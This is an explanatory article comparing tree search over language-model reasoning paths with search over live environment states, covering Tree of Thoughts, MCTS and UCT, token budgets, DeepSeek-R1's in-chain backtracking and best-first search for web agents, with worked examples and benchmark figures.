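# Tree search for language-model agents: searching environment states versus searching reasoning paths

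## Reasoning paths and environment states: the two kinds of search

Tree search lets a language-model agent try several ways of continuing a task before it commits to one. Such an agent is a program that lets a language model operate something outside itself, such as a web browser, a search engine or a code repository. Ordinarily the agent follows a single sequence of steps from start to finish, and an early mistake stays in it. A tree search keeps several partial attempts, scores them, extends those that look best, and backtracks to an earlier point when an attempt fails. Text search explores reasoning paths, which are sequences of intermediate steps that the model writes with no outside input between them. Environment search explores actions that the agent executes, and records what happened.

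A shopping task from *VisualWebArena* (2024), a benchmark built on working copies of real websites, shows the difference. The agent must add two different canned fruits of the same brand to a shop's comparison list. In *Tree Search for Language Model Agents*, Koh, McAleer and colleagues (2024) tested an agent based on GPT-4o on this task. Without search, the agent added the first can, went back to the home page at its third step and never reached the second can. With search, the same model added the first can, backtracked from unproductive branches, typed a query into the search box and added a matching second can.

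A text search on this task would branch on plans. Once the first can is on the list, the model might write three continuations: look for related products, use the search box, or open the canned-fruit category. It could extend each plan by several sentences and judge which reads best before interacting with the shop again, so any new product it mentioned would be a guess. An environment search would branch on clicks and keystrokes. It would open the category page in one branch, submit the query in another, and store the resulting page with each branch.

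### Agents, states and observations

*ReAct* (Yao, Zhao and colleagues, 2022) describes an agent as a loop. At each time step, the agent receives an observation from the environment and chooses an action based on the context, which is the sequence of observations and actions so far. On the websites that Koh and colleagues used, an action is a click, some typing, a scroll, a move between pages or tabs, or a stop command that ends the attempt with an answer. The observation is some rendering of the current page. In *WebArena-Pro* (2026), a benchmark of 300 web tasks, it consists of a screenshot and an accessibility tree, which is a structured outline of the page's elements.

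The state is the full condition of the environment. For an online shop, it includes the product database, the comparison list, the scroll position and any text already in a form. The agent sees only part of this, which is called partial observability. The standard formal model for such problems is the Markov decision process, which consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a transition model that gives the probability of each next state, and a reward function. *A Survey of Monte Carlo Tree Search Methods* (Browne, Powley and colleagues, 2012) notes that the partially observable version also needs the probability of each observation in each state. Koh and colleagues simplify the transitions by assuming that the same action in the same state always has the same result. Their reward is 1 for a completed task and 0 otherwise.

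In chain-of-thought, a model writes intermediate steps between a question and its answer, with each step conditioned on the question and the steps before it. This yields one reasoning path. ReAct interleaves such reasoning with actions by adding language to the actions the agent can take. A thought changes only the context, not the environment, and returns no observation. A ReAct agent in the shop might write that it needs the brand of the first can, open the product page, read the brand and then write its next thought. The agent still follows a single path without branches.

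### Trees

The root of a search tree represents the initial situation, and each node below it represents one way of continuing from there. A node's depth is its number of steps from the root. The branching factor is the number of children each node has, and the frontier is the set of nodes the search can still continue from.

Sharon (2026), in *Tree of Thoughts as a Classical Heuristic Search Problem*, estimates that a node could in principle have roughly as many children as the vocabulary size raised to the power of the thought's length in tokens. The model therefore samples only a handful, so expanding the same node twice can give different children. Even with a branching factor of five, a full tree has 3,125 nodes at depth five. Koh and colleagues used that branching factor and depth but limited each search to 20 node expansions, so nearly all of such a tree stayed unexplored.

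### The two nodes side by side

In text search, *Tree of Thoughts* (Yao, Yu and colleagues, 2023) turns chain-of-thought into a tree and defines a node as the input plus the thoughts so far, [x, z₁, …, zᵢ]. *Language Agent Tree Search Unifies Reasoning, Acting, and Planning in Language Models* (Zhou, Yan and colleagues, 2023) does the same for ReAct, and its node is the input plus the actions and observations so far, [x, a₁, …, aᵢ, o₁, …, oᵢ]. Both nodes are strings that a program can put back into a prompt, but the string in an environment node records a state that exists outside the text.

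| | Text node | Environment node |
|---|---|---|
| Contents | Input and thoughts so far | Input, actions and observations so far, tied to a state outside the model |
| One step | The model writes a thought | The agent executes an action |
| Who computes the next state | The model writes the thought and the program appends it | The website, code interpreter or file system |
| Copying | Free: duplicate the text | The record is free to copy; the state needs a replay or a snapshot |
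| What can score it | The model's judgement of the path; a program, where it can check the answer | The same judges with the observations in view; also test results, error messages or a reward from the environment |

Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2026) say in *When LLM Meets Tree Search* that the "environment" in text search is simply the evolving text, so each step fully determines the next state. Sharon adds that a sequence of thoughts also implies a configuration of the world, the one that would result from carrying the thoughts out. In the Game of 24, for example, the player combines four numbers by arithmetic to make 24. Given 4, 9, 10 and 13, a model can write 13 − 9 = 4 and then 10 − 4 = 6, or the same two equations in the opposite order. The two orders produce different text nodes, but both leave the numbers 4 and 6, so a search that treats them as distinct does the remaining work twice.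 The implied configuration is exact in this puzzle because the input contains all the relevant information, but in the shop it is only a prediction.

The resemblance between the two strings is most misleading when a search has to return to an earlier node. Zhou and colleagues motivate their method by noting that, for many language-model tasks, a program can return to any step by pasting the earlier text back in. This restores a text node, but in an environment node it restores only the record. A can added to a site's comparison list stays there. Zhou and colleagues limit themselves to tasks where going back is feasible. Koh and colleagues worked on sites with lasting state, so they had to reset the site and replay the actions that led to the node.

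In *TreeFlex* (Li, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), each node stores the context and the environment state in separate fields. In software tasks, the environment field holds a snapshot of the code repository. In document research, it is empty because reading a document from a fixed collection doesn't change the collection. An environment search over such a collection is therefore nearly as easy to rewind as a text search, even though every node contains outside observations.

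To score a partial solution, the model in Tree of Thoughts may label it "sure", "maybe" or "impossible". In Koh and colleagues' web agent, the value function is a second prompt to a model, which takes the task and the pages seen so far and returns a number between 0 and 1. The value function uses observations because the true state may include database entries that the agent cannot access.

### Four search orders

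Breadth-first search expands every node at one depth before it moves to the next, which usually takes too much computation when a language model is involved. Tree of Thoughts uses a version that keeps only the few most promising nodes at each level and permanently drops the rest, a method called beam search. On the Game of 24, where a solution takes three steps, it keeps five nodes at each level.

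Depth-first search follows the most promising child at each level until it reaches an answer or a node the scorer rates as hopeless. Then it backtracks to the parent and tries the next child.

Best-first search keeps the frontier as a queue sorted by score and always expands the top node, wherever it is in the tree. Koh and colleagues use this method to search over web pages. A\*, a classical form of best-first search, ranks nodes by the cost so far plus an estimate of the remaining cost, and it guarantees an optimal solution if the estimate never exceeds the true cost. None of the language-model searches that Sharon surveys has this guarantee, because their estimates come from a model's judgement or its probabilities, which can be too high.

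Monte Carlo tree search (MCTS) estimates the value of a node from the results of complete attempts that pass through it. Browne and colleagues divide each round into four steps:

1. Selection: starting at the root, descend through the tree by a rule that picks one child at each level.
2. Expansion: add one or more new children to the node at the end of that descent.
3. Simulation: play on from a new child until the task ends.
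4. Backpropagation: use the final result to update the average value and the visit count of every node along the path.

The path down the tree and the simulation together make one rollout, a complete attempt from first action to last. (Usage varies, and some papers give that name to the simulation alone.)

The usual selection rule is UCT, short for "upper confidence bounds applied to trees", which Kocsis and Szepesvári, in *Bandit based Monte-Carlo Planning*, introduced in 2006. In the notation of Zhou and colleagues, the search picks the child s of parent p with the highest

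UCT(s) = V(s) + w · √( ln N(p) / N(s) )

V(s) is the average result of the rollouts through s, N is the number of visits, and w is a weight that the designer sets. V(s) favours children with good results so far, while the square root favours children with few visits, whose averages are still unreliable.

Suppose the search has passed through one page of the shop ten times. Seven rollouts opened the canned-fruit category and averaged 0.6, and three used the search box and averaged 0.4. With w = 1, the category scores 0.6 + √(2.303/7) ≈ 1.17 and the search box scores 0.4 + √(2.303/3) ≈ 1.28, so the search tries the search box again despite its lower average. If that rollout earns 0, the search box's average falls to (3 × 0.4 + 0)/4 = 0.3. Its score is then 1.07, against 1.19 for the category, and the search switches back to the category. With w = 0.5, the search would have chosen the category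 for the eleventh rollout, because the category would have scored 0.89 and the search box 0.84. A child with no visits has an infinite score, so the search tries every child once before it repeats any.

Different papers use different forms of the rule, so copying a value of w requires checking which form it belongs to. For results between 0 and 1, the constant in Kocsis and Szepesvári's analysis gives w = √2. Browne and colleagues use a version whose second term is √2 times as large, so the same constant gives w = 2.

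Kocsis and Szepesvári also proved that the chance of choosing a wrong action at the root approaches zero as the number of rollouts grows. On artificial two-player games with B moves per turn and D turns, the number of rollouts that UCT needed grew roughly as B^(D/2), which is about 4,000 for eight moves and eight turns. But Wei and colleagues list 20 to 50 rollouts as typical for language-model agents. With so few rollouts, the search's success probably depends far more on good proposals and good scores than on this guarantee.

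Sharon finds some relation between solution length and search order in a sample of a dozen implementations. Implementations compare many alternatives at each step where solutions are short, but tend to follow one path to its end before comparing it with others where solutions are longer, as depth-first search and MCTS do. Sharon does not claim that solution length causes the choice. TreeFlex has no fixed search order. Instead, the model reads a short summary of every node and picks where to resume.

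### The benchmarks

Most of the experiments on these searches use one or more of eight benchmarks.

- Game of 24: the arithmetic puzzle described above. Yao and colleagues tested Tree of Thoughts on 100 of the harder games from an online collection.
- HotPotQA: questions that require reasoning over two or more Wikipedia passages.
- HumanEval: programming problems, with unit tests to check the code.
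- WebShop: a simulated and simplified shopping site with real-world data.
- WebArena: 812 tasks on self-hosted web applications. *WebArena* (2023) lists a shop, a discussion forum, a site for collaborative software development and a content-management system, and Koh and colleagues count a map site as well. Humans complete 78% of the tasks.
- VisualWebArena: 910 tasks on a classifieds site, a forum and a shop, all of which require the agent to interpret images. In 46 of them the goal is unachievable, and the agent has to stop and give the reason. Humans complete 89%.
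- SWE-bench Verified: 500 problems from GitHub issues in open-source Python projects. The agent must change the code so that tests it cannot see will pass.
- BrowseComp-Plus: research questions that the agent answers from a fixed collection of web documents. *BrowseComp-Plus* (2025) draws them from BrowseComp, an earlier set of 1,266 questions for agents on the open web, and adds distracting documents on purpose. *CORE* (2026) gives the exact size as 830 questions and 100,195 documents.

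OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of 138 problems that one of the company's models did not solve consistently. Reviewers found serious faults in the tests or problem description for 59.4% of them. Every frontier model that OpenAI probed could reproduce the original fix, or verbatim details of the problem statement, for some tasks. OpenAI has stopped reporting scores on the benchmark. Memorisation should distort a comparison of two search methods on the same underlying model less than a ranking of models, since both methods start with the same memorised material. However, faulty tests can still reject a correct fix that a better search has found.

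## How to search over reasoning paths in text

Most later text searches build on Tree of Thoughts, which Yao and colleagues introduced in 2023. In this method, a language model writes candidate steps and evaluates partial paths, while an ordinary program stores the tree, picks the node to extend and assembles each prompt. A designer must decide what counts as a thought, how the model generates candidates, how it evaluates them, and in what order the program explores them.

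### The four choices

The right size for a thought depends on the task. In the Game of 24 it is one equation, in a crossword it is a word to fill in, and in a creative-writing task it is a short plan for the whole passage. Yao and colleagues recommend a unit small enough for the model to write several good and different candidates, but large enough for it to judge how promising each one is. A single token, the word fragment a model writes at each step, is usually too small to judge, while a whole book is too long to write coherently as one thought. The program also needs a rule for where a thought ends, and Sharon lists a delimiter, a new line and a length limit as examples.

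To generate long thoughts, the program can send the same prompt several times, because two sampled paragraphs are rarely alike. With short thoughts, this would often return the same equation, so the program asks for a list of candidates in one call. Sharon warns that such lists can still be narrow, because models tend to fall back on a few likely ideas. The items may be worded differently but vary less in substance than separate samples would. The program can also drop text that isn't an equation, or an equation that reuses a number, such as 9 − 4 = 5 in a branch that has already used the 9.

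The model can evaluate nodes one at a time or against each other. In the Game of 24, it labels each node separately after trying a few quick combinations of the remaining numbers. For 5, 5 and 14 it can immediately find 5 + 5 + 14 = 24, and it can reject 1, 2 and 3 as too small. Comparison works better for qualities such as the coherence of a passage, where a single score would mean little. In the writing task, the model writes five plans, votes five times on which is best, and then does the same with five passages based on the winning plan. Sharon separates this evaluation from the goal test, which decides whether a path is already a solution. In the Game of 24, the goal test is arithmetic and needs no model.

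Yao and colleagues used beam search on the Game of 24 and the writing task, where paths are short, and depth-first search on crosswords, where a path can have ten steps. They left MCTS for future work. Reasoning via Planning (RAP), a method from the same year, already used MCTS and also had the model predict the state after each step.

### A search on 4, 9, 10 and 13

The first equation combines two of the four numbers. There are six pairs, and six ways to combine each pair if both orders of subtraction and division count, which makes 36 possible first steps. The second equation then has 18 possibilities and the third has six, so the full tree contains 3,888 paths. A short program could try them all. A language model proposes only some of them, for example these seven:

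| First equation | Numbers left | Can they still make 24? |
|---|---|---|
| 13 − 9 = 4 | 4, 4, 10 | Yes: 4 × (10 − 4) |
| 10 − 4 = 6 | 6, 9, 13 | Yes: 6 × (13 − 9) |
| 13 − 10 = 3 | 3, 4, 9 | Yes: 4 × (9 − 3) |
| 9 + 10 = 19 | 4, 13, 19 | Yes: 4 × (19 − 13) |
| 4 + 9 = 13 | 10, 13, 13 | No |
| 4 × 9 = 36 | 10, 13, 36 | No |
| 10 × 13 = 130 | 4, 9, 130 | No |

The search doesn't have the last column, so it must rely on the model's labels. Suppose the program keeps five nodes at each level. The model labels the last two nodes "impossible" because 36 and 130 look too large, and the program drops them. The node with 10, 13 and 13 is also a dead end, but it isn't obviously wrong, so the model labels it "maybe" and the program keeps it.

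At the second level, each node has only two numbers left. From 4, 4 and 10, the step 10 − 4 = 6 leaves 4 and 6, which make 24. The step 4 + 4 = 8 leaves 8 and 10, which don't, so the program prunes that node. Every continuation of 10, 13 and 13 also fails. For instance, 13 − 10 = 3 leaves 3 and 13. The other three good nodes also lead to 4 and 6, through 13 − 9, 9 − 3 and 19 − 13, so four of the five places at this level can hold the same two numbers. These duplicates are harmless here, but in a harder puzzle they could take the place of a different partial solution. The program can prevent this by comparing the remaining numbers and merging nodes that match.

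At the third level the model writes 4 × 6 = 24. It then combines the three equations on one path into (13 − 9) × (10 − 4) = 24, and the program checks that each input number appears exactly once.

With a breadth of one, the program would keep only one node at each level, so the search could not recover if it kept 10, 13 and 13 after the first step.

### Results with GPT-4 in 2023

Yao and colleagues ran this search with GPT-4 in May 2023 on 100 games. Chain-of-thought solved 4% of them, Tree of Thoughts with a breadth of one solved 45%, and a breadth of five solved 74%. Even a breadth of one differs from an ordinary chain, because the model proposes and evaluates several equations before the program keeps one. This selection matters because about 60% of the chain-of-thought samples had already failed after the first equation.

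A fairer comparison gives chain-of-thought a similar amount of computation. With 100 independent samples per game, at least one was correct in 49% of games. The samples used about 6,700 generated tokens per game and cost $0.47, while the tree search used 5,500 and cost $0.74. Yao and colleagues call the 49% an oracle result because it assumes the correct sample can be identified. But in this game a few lines of code can check each sample without an answer key, so a real system could reach the same figure. The tree search's advantage at similar token use is therefore about 25 percentage points, not 70. Majority voting over 100 samples, which doesn't use this check, solved only 9% of games.

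The researchers also tried the weaker GPT-3.5 in each of the model's two jobs. With GPT-4 proposing equations and GPT-3.5 evaluating them, the search solved 64% of games. The reverse arrangement solved 31%, and GPT-3.5 alone solved 19%. On this task, the quality of the proposals mattered more than the quality of the evaluations.

The Game of 24 suits text search unusually well because nothing outside the text affects which step is right. The answer is also easy to check, and comparing first steps is useful because an early mistake ruins the whole path.

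Yao and colleagues also tried a simpler version of the method on two sets of ordinary questions, using 100 questions from each, and the gains were much smaller. Accuracy rose from 86% to 90% on GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems, and from 82% to 83% on StrategyQA, whose yes-or-no questions depend on background facts. They attribute the StrategyQA result to missing knowledge, because more reasoning paths won't supply a fact the model doesn't know.

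Backtracking also helped with crosswords, but the model's lack of knowledge again caused errors. On 20 small puzzles, the depth-first search got 60% of words right, against 15.6% for chain-of-thought, and completed four puzzles. Without backtracking, it got 20% right and completed one. The model sometimes rejected correct branches because it did not recognise a rare word. For example, it took "agend", an obsolete form of "agendum", for a misspelling of "agenda". Yao and colleagues suggest looking such words up, which would bring in information from outside the reasoning path.

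In the writing task, people preferred the tree-search passage in 41 of 100 pairs and the chain-of-thought passage in 21. GPT-4 also rated the tree-search passages higher, at 7.56 against 6.93 on a ten-point scale. However, passages scored 7.67 when the model revised a single draft up to five times, so the gain did not require branching.

### What a larger budget buys

A search budget limits the resources a search may use, such as tokens. A larger budget can improve answers by letting the search consider more alternatives, but three studies from 2026 found that this depends on how the search uses the budget.

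In *Beyond Fixed Budgets*, Mahila, Maurya and colleagues (2026) tested two text searches with limits of 3,000, 5,000, 8,000 and 10,000 output tokens per problem. They ran Llama-3.2-3B and Llama-3.1-8B on GSM8K and on Math500, a set of 500 mathematics problems of varied difficulty. With the 8B model and 3,000 tokens, one of the searches, a form of MCTS called DPTS, produced no complete answer on 74% of the Math500 problems. The researchers call this a cold start, because until enough rollouts have finished, the node values are mostly noise and the search explores almost at random. At 10,000 tokens, the share without an answer fell to 31%. With the 3B model, accuracy on Math500 rose from 23.4% at 3,000 tokens to 45.5% at 10,000.

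The other search, SSDP, saves tokens by merging similar sibling nodes, and permanently discards the unexplored children of the node it removes. With a 3,000-token limit, it reached an answer on more than twice as many Math500 problems as DPTS. But it used only about 2,000 tokens on average at every limit, because it ran out of nodes to extend. On GSM8K with the 3B model, it ran out on 1,308 of 1,319 problems at the 3,000-token limit, and accuracy was 23.7%. Searches with the 8B model also nearly always ran out of nodes on GSM8K, but about 94% of them had already found an answer, and accuracy was 56.6%. Running out of nodes is therefore most damaging when it happens before the search has reached an answer. The study did not include ordinary chain-of-thought, so we can't tell whether either search was worth the tokens it used.

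Ugadiarov, Kuratov and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Tree Search for LLMs*, found that a larger search budget could even lower accuracy. They tested a search modeled on AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for chess, shogi and Go. The search combines MCTS with a trained value network and selects nodes by PUCT, a variant of UCT that explores a step more if the model considers it likely. They fine-tuned Llama2-7B for each task. Their own version, ReSCALE, uses the same model and value network but selects steps differently. The table gives average accuracy over several settings.

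| Task | Search | Small budget | Medium budget | Large budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | AlphaZero-style | 56.0% | 56.7% | 53.6% |
| GSM8K | ReSCALE | 55.1% | 57.9% | 58.4% |
| Game of 24 | AlphaZero-style | 74.4% | 84.3% | 82.9% |
| Game of 24 | ReSCALE | 71.6% | 83.4% | 85.3% |

On GSM8K, the small budget was 500 to 2,000 tokens, the medium one 6,000 to 8,000 and the large one 16,000 to 18,000. The Game of 24 budgets were lower, with a maximum of 6,000.

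In trees that had led to wrong answers, the researchers found that the AlphaZero-style search had concentrated its visits on a few steps. Because the search favours the most visited step when it makes its final choice, extra simulations only strengthened an early lead. ReSCALE changes the search at the root of the tree in two ways. It adds random noise from a Gumbel distribution to the log-probability of each candidate step and keeps the steps with the highest totals, which is equivalent to sampling without replacement. It then divides the simulation budget by Sequential Halving, so every candidate gets a trial before any one of them can use up the budget. With eight candidates and 24 simulations, for example, each candidate gets one simulation in the first round, the best four get two each in the second, and the best two get four each in the third.

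In a separate test on GSM8K, ReSCALE scored 60.1%. Accuracy fell by 4.7 points without Sequential Halving and by 1.7 points without the Gumbel noise, so most of the benefit came from how the search divided up its simulations. Still, the gain on GSM8K was modest, at about three points for roughly ten times as many tokens. Best-of-n, which samples n independent answers and keeps the one a scorer rates highest, reached 53.4% on GSM8K with 32 samples and 3,500 tokens. It reached only 54.1% on the Game of 24, so tree search helped far more on that puzzle than on school arithmetic.

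Miyamoto, Oba and Okazaki (2026), in *Aligning Tree-Search Policies with Fixed Token Budgets in Test-Time Scaling of LLMs*, built the remaining budget into the selection rule itself. If the search has used C of its B tokens, the unspent share is ρ = 1 − C/B. Budget-guided MCTS then scores child s of parent p as

V(s) + ρ · c · P(s) · √( ln m(p) / m(s) )

V(s) is the average value in the branch below s, P(s) is a prior preference for s, m counts the expanded nodes in a branch, and c is a fixed weight. Without ρ, this would be the paper's ordinary MCTS rule. Suppose one branch has an average value of 0.6 and an exploration term of 0.3, while another has 0.5 for both. At the start, the second branch leads by 1.0 to 0.9. Once the search has used three quarters of its budget, ρ is 0.25 and the first branch leads by 0.675 to 0.625. As the budget runs down, the method also gives deep unfinished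 nodes a growing bonus and becomes less likely to open new branches. The search therefore starts broadly and then concentrates on finishing a few paths.

The researchers compared it with ordinary MCTS and with repeated sampling of complete solutions. These are the results on the hardest level of MATH500:

| Model | Method | 10,000 tokens | 20,000 tokens | 30,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | Repeated sampling | 39.3% | 43.8% | 45.0% |
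| Llama-3.1-8B | MCTS | 33.3% | 40.6% | 43.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Budget-guided MCTS | 39.3% | 46.5% | 44.3% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Repeated sampling | 63.2% | 66.4% | 70.2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | MCTS | 61.9% | 65.7% | 65.9% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Budget-guided MCTS | 66.2% | 69.9% | 71.1% |
| Qwen3-32B | Repeated sampling | 76.6% | 76.1% | 76.6% |
| Qwen3-32B | MCTS | 70.4% | 77.9% | 79.1% |
| Qwen3-32B | Budget-guided MCTS | 78.4% | 80.1% | 80.9% |

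Ordinary MCTS did worse than repeated sampling in seven of the nine comparisons, while budget-guided MCTS did better in seven, by 0.9 to 4.3 points. On problems from AIME, a high-school mathematics competition, Qwen3-32B with 30,000 tokens scored 35.0% with budget-guided MCTS and 30.6% with repeated sampling, a difference of fewer than three problems out of 60. The budgets don't include the compute used by the separate 7-billion-parameter model that scores the nodes. Tree search calls that model after every step, whereas repeated sampling calls it only once per solution.

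Miyamoto and colleagues switched off Qwen3-32B's reasoning mode because it would have used up much of the token budget. Their results therefore don't apply directly to models that explore alternatives at length before they answer.

### Exploring and revising within a single chain

A model can also do something like a search within one long reasoning path, without a program managing a tree. It writes an attempt, finds a problem, writes that it is going back to an earlier point, and tries something else. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), a report by the Chinese company DeepSeek, describes how this behaviour developed during reinforcement learning, a form of training that makes rewarded outputs more likely.

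For its experimental model R1-Zero, DeepSeek sampled 16 outputs for each question. Simple rules rewarded a correct final answer and the required format, but nothing rewarded the individual steps. The training method then compared each output with its group:

A = (r − mean of the group's rewards) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

Here r is the output's own reward. If four of the 16 outputs are correct and the reward depends only on correctness, each correct output gets A ≈ 1.73 and each wrong one gets A ≈ −0.58. Training makes outputs with positive A more likely and the others less likely. A chain that contains a mistake, corrects it and reaches the right answer gets the same reward as one with no mistakes, so training can reinforce the correction along with the rest of the chain.

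During training, R1-Zero's accuracy on AIME 2024 rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, and its outputs became much longer. The word "wait" suddenly became more common in passages where the model went back over earlier steps. While solving √(a − √(a + x)) = x, an intermediate version squared both sides twice, reached a fourth-degree equation, then stopped and started again from the original equation.

Backtracking within a single chain of reasoning differs from backtracking in Tree of Thoughts, where the program leaves the failed branch out of the next prompt when it returns to an earlier node. In a single chain, the failed attempt stays in the context. Later steps can use the reason it failed, but the model has to keep processing the attempt and may repeat the same error. A single chain also has no queue of unexplored nodes, so nothing ensures that the model returns to an alternative it set aside.

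The amount of exploration varies with the difficulty of the problem. The finished DeepSeek-R1 model solved 61.8% of 366 competition problems from 2024, using an average of 8,793 reasoning tokens per problem. It used fewer than 7,000 on easy problems and more than 18,000 on the hardest.

Reinforcement learning may not have created these abilities from nothing. In Science News' *A look under the hood of DeepSeek’s AI models*, the computer scientist Subbarao Kambhampati explains that training can improve performance by taking a correct answer that was already among the base model's 15 most likely and making it the most likely. The base model's training data may also have included outputs from other companies' models.

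Longer chains do not help every model. Agarwal, Sengupta and Chakraborty (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Test-Time Compute for Large Language Models*, compared short and long chains on problems for which they had both. On hard problems, R1 was correct in 61% of its short chains and 48% of its long ones, while Qwen3-32B was correct in 22% of its short chains and 45% of its long ones. Agarwal et al. suspect that the difference comes from the reinforcement-learning methods used to train the models.

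Which method works better also depends on the task. *To Backtrack or Not to Backtrack* (2025) compared backtracking within one chain with best-of-n sampling, and found that sampling did better on Countdown, a generalisation of the Game of 24 with other targets and more numbers, while backtracking did better on Sudoku. Models that could backtrack also gained more from reinforcement learning than models that could not.

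### DeepSeek's unsuccessful attempt at MCTS

DeepSeek also tried to build tree search into training. The researchers prompted the model to tag its reasoning steps so that a search could branch between them. They ran MCTS on a set of questions, guided by an already trained value model. Then they trained both the main model and the value model on the resulting answers and repeated the process. They took inspiration from AlphaGo and AlphaZero, which had improved at board games through repeated search and training.

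DeepSeek ran into two difficulties as it scaled up the attempt. Chess has a fairly well-defined set of moves, but the number of possible texts grows exponentially with their length. DeepSeek limited how far the search could extend each node, which could leave the model stuck on a path that was only better than its close alternatives. The search also depended on a value model at every step, and DeepSeek found it hard to train one that could judge small steps. As a result, it could not reproduce the steady improvement that had made AlphaGo successful.

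DeepSeek gives no scores for this experiment and says the failure doesn't rule out the approach. Its conclusion is about training, and it still considers MCTS useful for improving a finished model's answers when a trained value model is available.

*TreeRL* (2025) and *DeepSearch* (2025) return to the training problem by using tree search during reinforcement learning. TreeRL uses the tree to reward individual steps as well as final answers. Qwen2.5-14B trained with TreeRL scored 28.0% on AIME 2024, but only 24.1% when the training left out a correction that gives less weight to steps shared by many branches.

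### Whether an external tree still helps reasoning models

Computation beyond a single chain of reasoning can still help a model that reasons at length. On AIME 2024, a single chain from DeepSeek-R1 was correct 79.8% of the time. Majority voting over several chains raised this to 86.7%, and at least one of 64 chains was correct on 90.0% of problems. *DeepSeek-R1* suggests that MCTS could complement long reasoning in the same way, but doesn't report testing this.

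Agarwal and colleagues tested beam search on several reasoning models, using AIME problems and GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. Accuracy fell sharply for R1 and QwQ-32B once the beam held more than two partial outputs, and stayed flat or declined for GPT-OSS-120B and Qwen3-32B. The search kept the partial outputs to which the model gave the highest probability, without separately judging whether the reasoning was promising. The result is therefore strong evidence against using probability to choose between long chains, but much weaker evidence about tree search with a good value function.

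In *LLM-First Search*, Herr, Rocktäschel and Raileanu (2025) let the model control more of the search. At each step, the model is prompted to decide whether to continue on the current path or switch to the best alternative in a queue. They tested this with GPT-4o and the reasoning model o3-mini on Countdown and Sudoku, against Tree of Thoughts, best-first search and MCTS. Their method did better on the harder tasks and used computation more efficiently, especially with the stronger model. It also avoided the tuning that MCTS needed. With GPT-4o, the overall score for MCTS ranged from 5.38 to 7.20 across three exploration weights.

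This suggests that a stronger model can make decisions otherwise left to a fixed search rule. But all three baselines were also external searches, so the comparison doesn't show whether o3-mini needed a tree. Testing that would require running the same reasoning model with a scored tree and with independent chains, using the same number of tokens for each. For DeepSeek-R1 on AIME 2024, the tree would have to beat the 86.7% that majority voting already achieves.

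## How to search over the states of a live environment

An environment search has the same parts as a text search, but the program must execute each step before scoring the result, and undo that step before trying another. Koh and colleagues developed such a search for realistic websites, and several later web agents build on it or use it as a baseline. Zhou and colleagues had already searched over actions in simpler environments such as WebShop.

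### Best-first search on a website

The search begins on the page the agent has reached so far. The designer sets a maximum depth d, a branching factor b, a budget c for the number of nodes to score, and a threshold θ above which a page counts as a likely solution. The program keeps a frontier sorted by score and repeats these steps:

1. Take the entry with the highest score from the frontier and bring the site to that state.
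2. Score the state from the task and the pages seen on the way there. If this is the best score so far, remember the state.
3. Stop if the score reaches θ or if the search has now scored c nodes.
4. If the node is above the maximum depth, ask the model for b candidate actions, execute them, and add the results to the frontier.
5. Return to step 1, which often means backtracking to another branch.

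When the search stops, the agent goes to the best state it found, which commits it to the actions on that path. If the task isn't finished, it starts a new search from there with an empty frontier. (The published pseudocode takes an entry from the frontier before it has put one in, so an implementation must first add the current state.)

To propose actions, the model writes 20 responses, each containing reasoning followed by an action. The program keeps the b most common actions. To score a page, a model that can read images receives the task, the latest screenshots, the previous actions and the page's address. It judges whether the attempt has succeeded (1), has failed (0), or has not succeeded yet but is on the right track (0.5). The score is the average of 20 such judgements, so a score of 0.5 could mean that all 20 were "on the right track", or that ten were "success" and ten "failure".

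A new child state starts with its parent's score and gets its own only when the search picks it, because a browser can be in only one state at a time. To score five children up front, the program would have to visit the first, return to the parent, visit the second, and so on. Koh and colleagues wanted to avoid this extra backtracking, which is slow on their sites.

The saving depends on when the program runs the actions. The pseudocode runs all b candidates during expansion, which already requires the extra returns to the parent. An implementation avoids these returns only if it stores each child as a list of actions and runs the last action when the search picks that child.

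### A worked example

The numbers in this example are invented. The task is again to add two canned fruits of the same brand to a comparison list, and the first can is already on it. The branching factor is 2, the budget is 6 and the threshold is 0.9. When two entries have the same score, the search picks the action that the model proposed more often.

| Round | State the search picks | Score in the frontier | Own score | What the search does next |
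|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Page of the first can | – | 0.30 | Adds "open the canned-fruit category" and "search for the brand" at 0.30 |
| 2 | Category page | 0.30 | 0.25 | Adds two actions at 0.25 |
| 3 | Search results | 0.30 | 0.50 | Adds "compare the first result" and "compare the second result" at 0.50 |
| 4 | First result on the list | 0.50 | 0.10 | Adds two actions at 0.10 |
| 5 | Second result on the list | 0.50 | 0.95 | Stops |

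In round 2, the category page scores lower than its parent. Its children enter the frontier at 0.25, below the unexplored brand search at 0.30, so the search changes branches. In round 4, the first result is another pack of the same fruit. That pack is now on the comparison list, so the program has to restore the earlier state before it tries the second result. The final score of 0.95 could come from 18 judgements of "success" and two of "on the right track". The agent then commits to two actions, searching for the brand and adding the second result.

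If the search had scored both children in round 1, it would have gone straight to the search results and never expanded the category page. Using the parent's score can waste an expansion in this way because siblings all get the same score. But with five children per node, scoring every child of 19 expanded nodes would take up to 95 visits, while the deferred version scores at most 20 states in total.

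### The cost of one decision

With the settings of Koh and colleagues (depth 5, branching factor 5, budget 20), the search can score 20 nodes, with 20 judgements each. It can expand only 19 of them, because it stops as soon as it has scored the twentieth. Each expansion takes 20 action samples, so the upper bound on model samples before the agent commits is

20 × 20 + 19 × 20 = 780

An agent without search needs one sample to choose an action. The small example above took 5 × 20 + 4 × 20 = 180 samples.

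The difference in tokens is much smaller than this bound suggests. In *ExACT* (2024), Yu, Peng and colleagues reran the same method on VisualWebArena with a five-minute limit per search. It used 4.2 to 5.4 times as many tokens as an agent without search, depending on the site. Token use is probably below the bound because many searches end early and 20 samples can share one long prompt.

### What the search added to GPT-4o

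Koh and colleagues ran their main experiments with the May 2024 version of GPT-4o, so the absolute scores are now dated. With and without search, the agent had to finish within five actions. Search raised success from 18.9% to 26.4% on VisualWebArena and from 15.0% to 19.2% on WebArena. Longer attempts would not have closed the gap, since an earlier GPT-4o agent without search had reached only 19.8% on VisualWebArena with up to 30 actions.

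Search also helped weaker agents, but part of the gain came from using a stronger model to score the pages. Search raised Llama-3-70B's success rate on VisualWebArena from 7.6% to 16.7% when GPT-4o scored the pages, and to 13.5% when the open model LLaVA-1.6-34B did.

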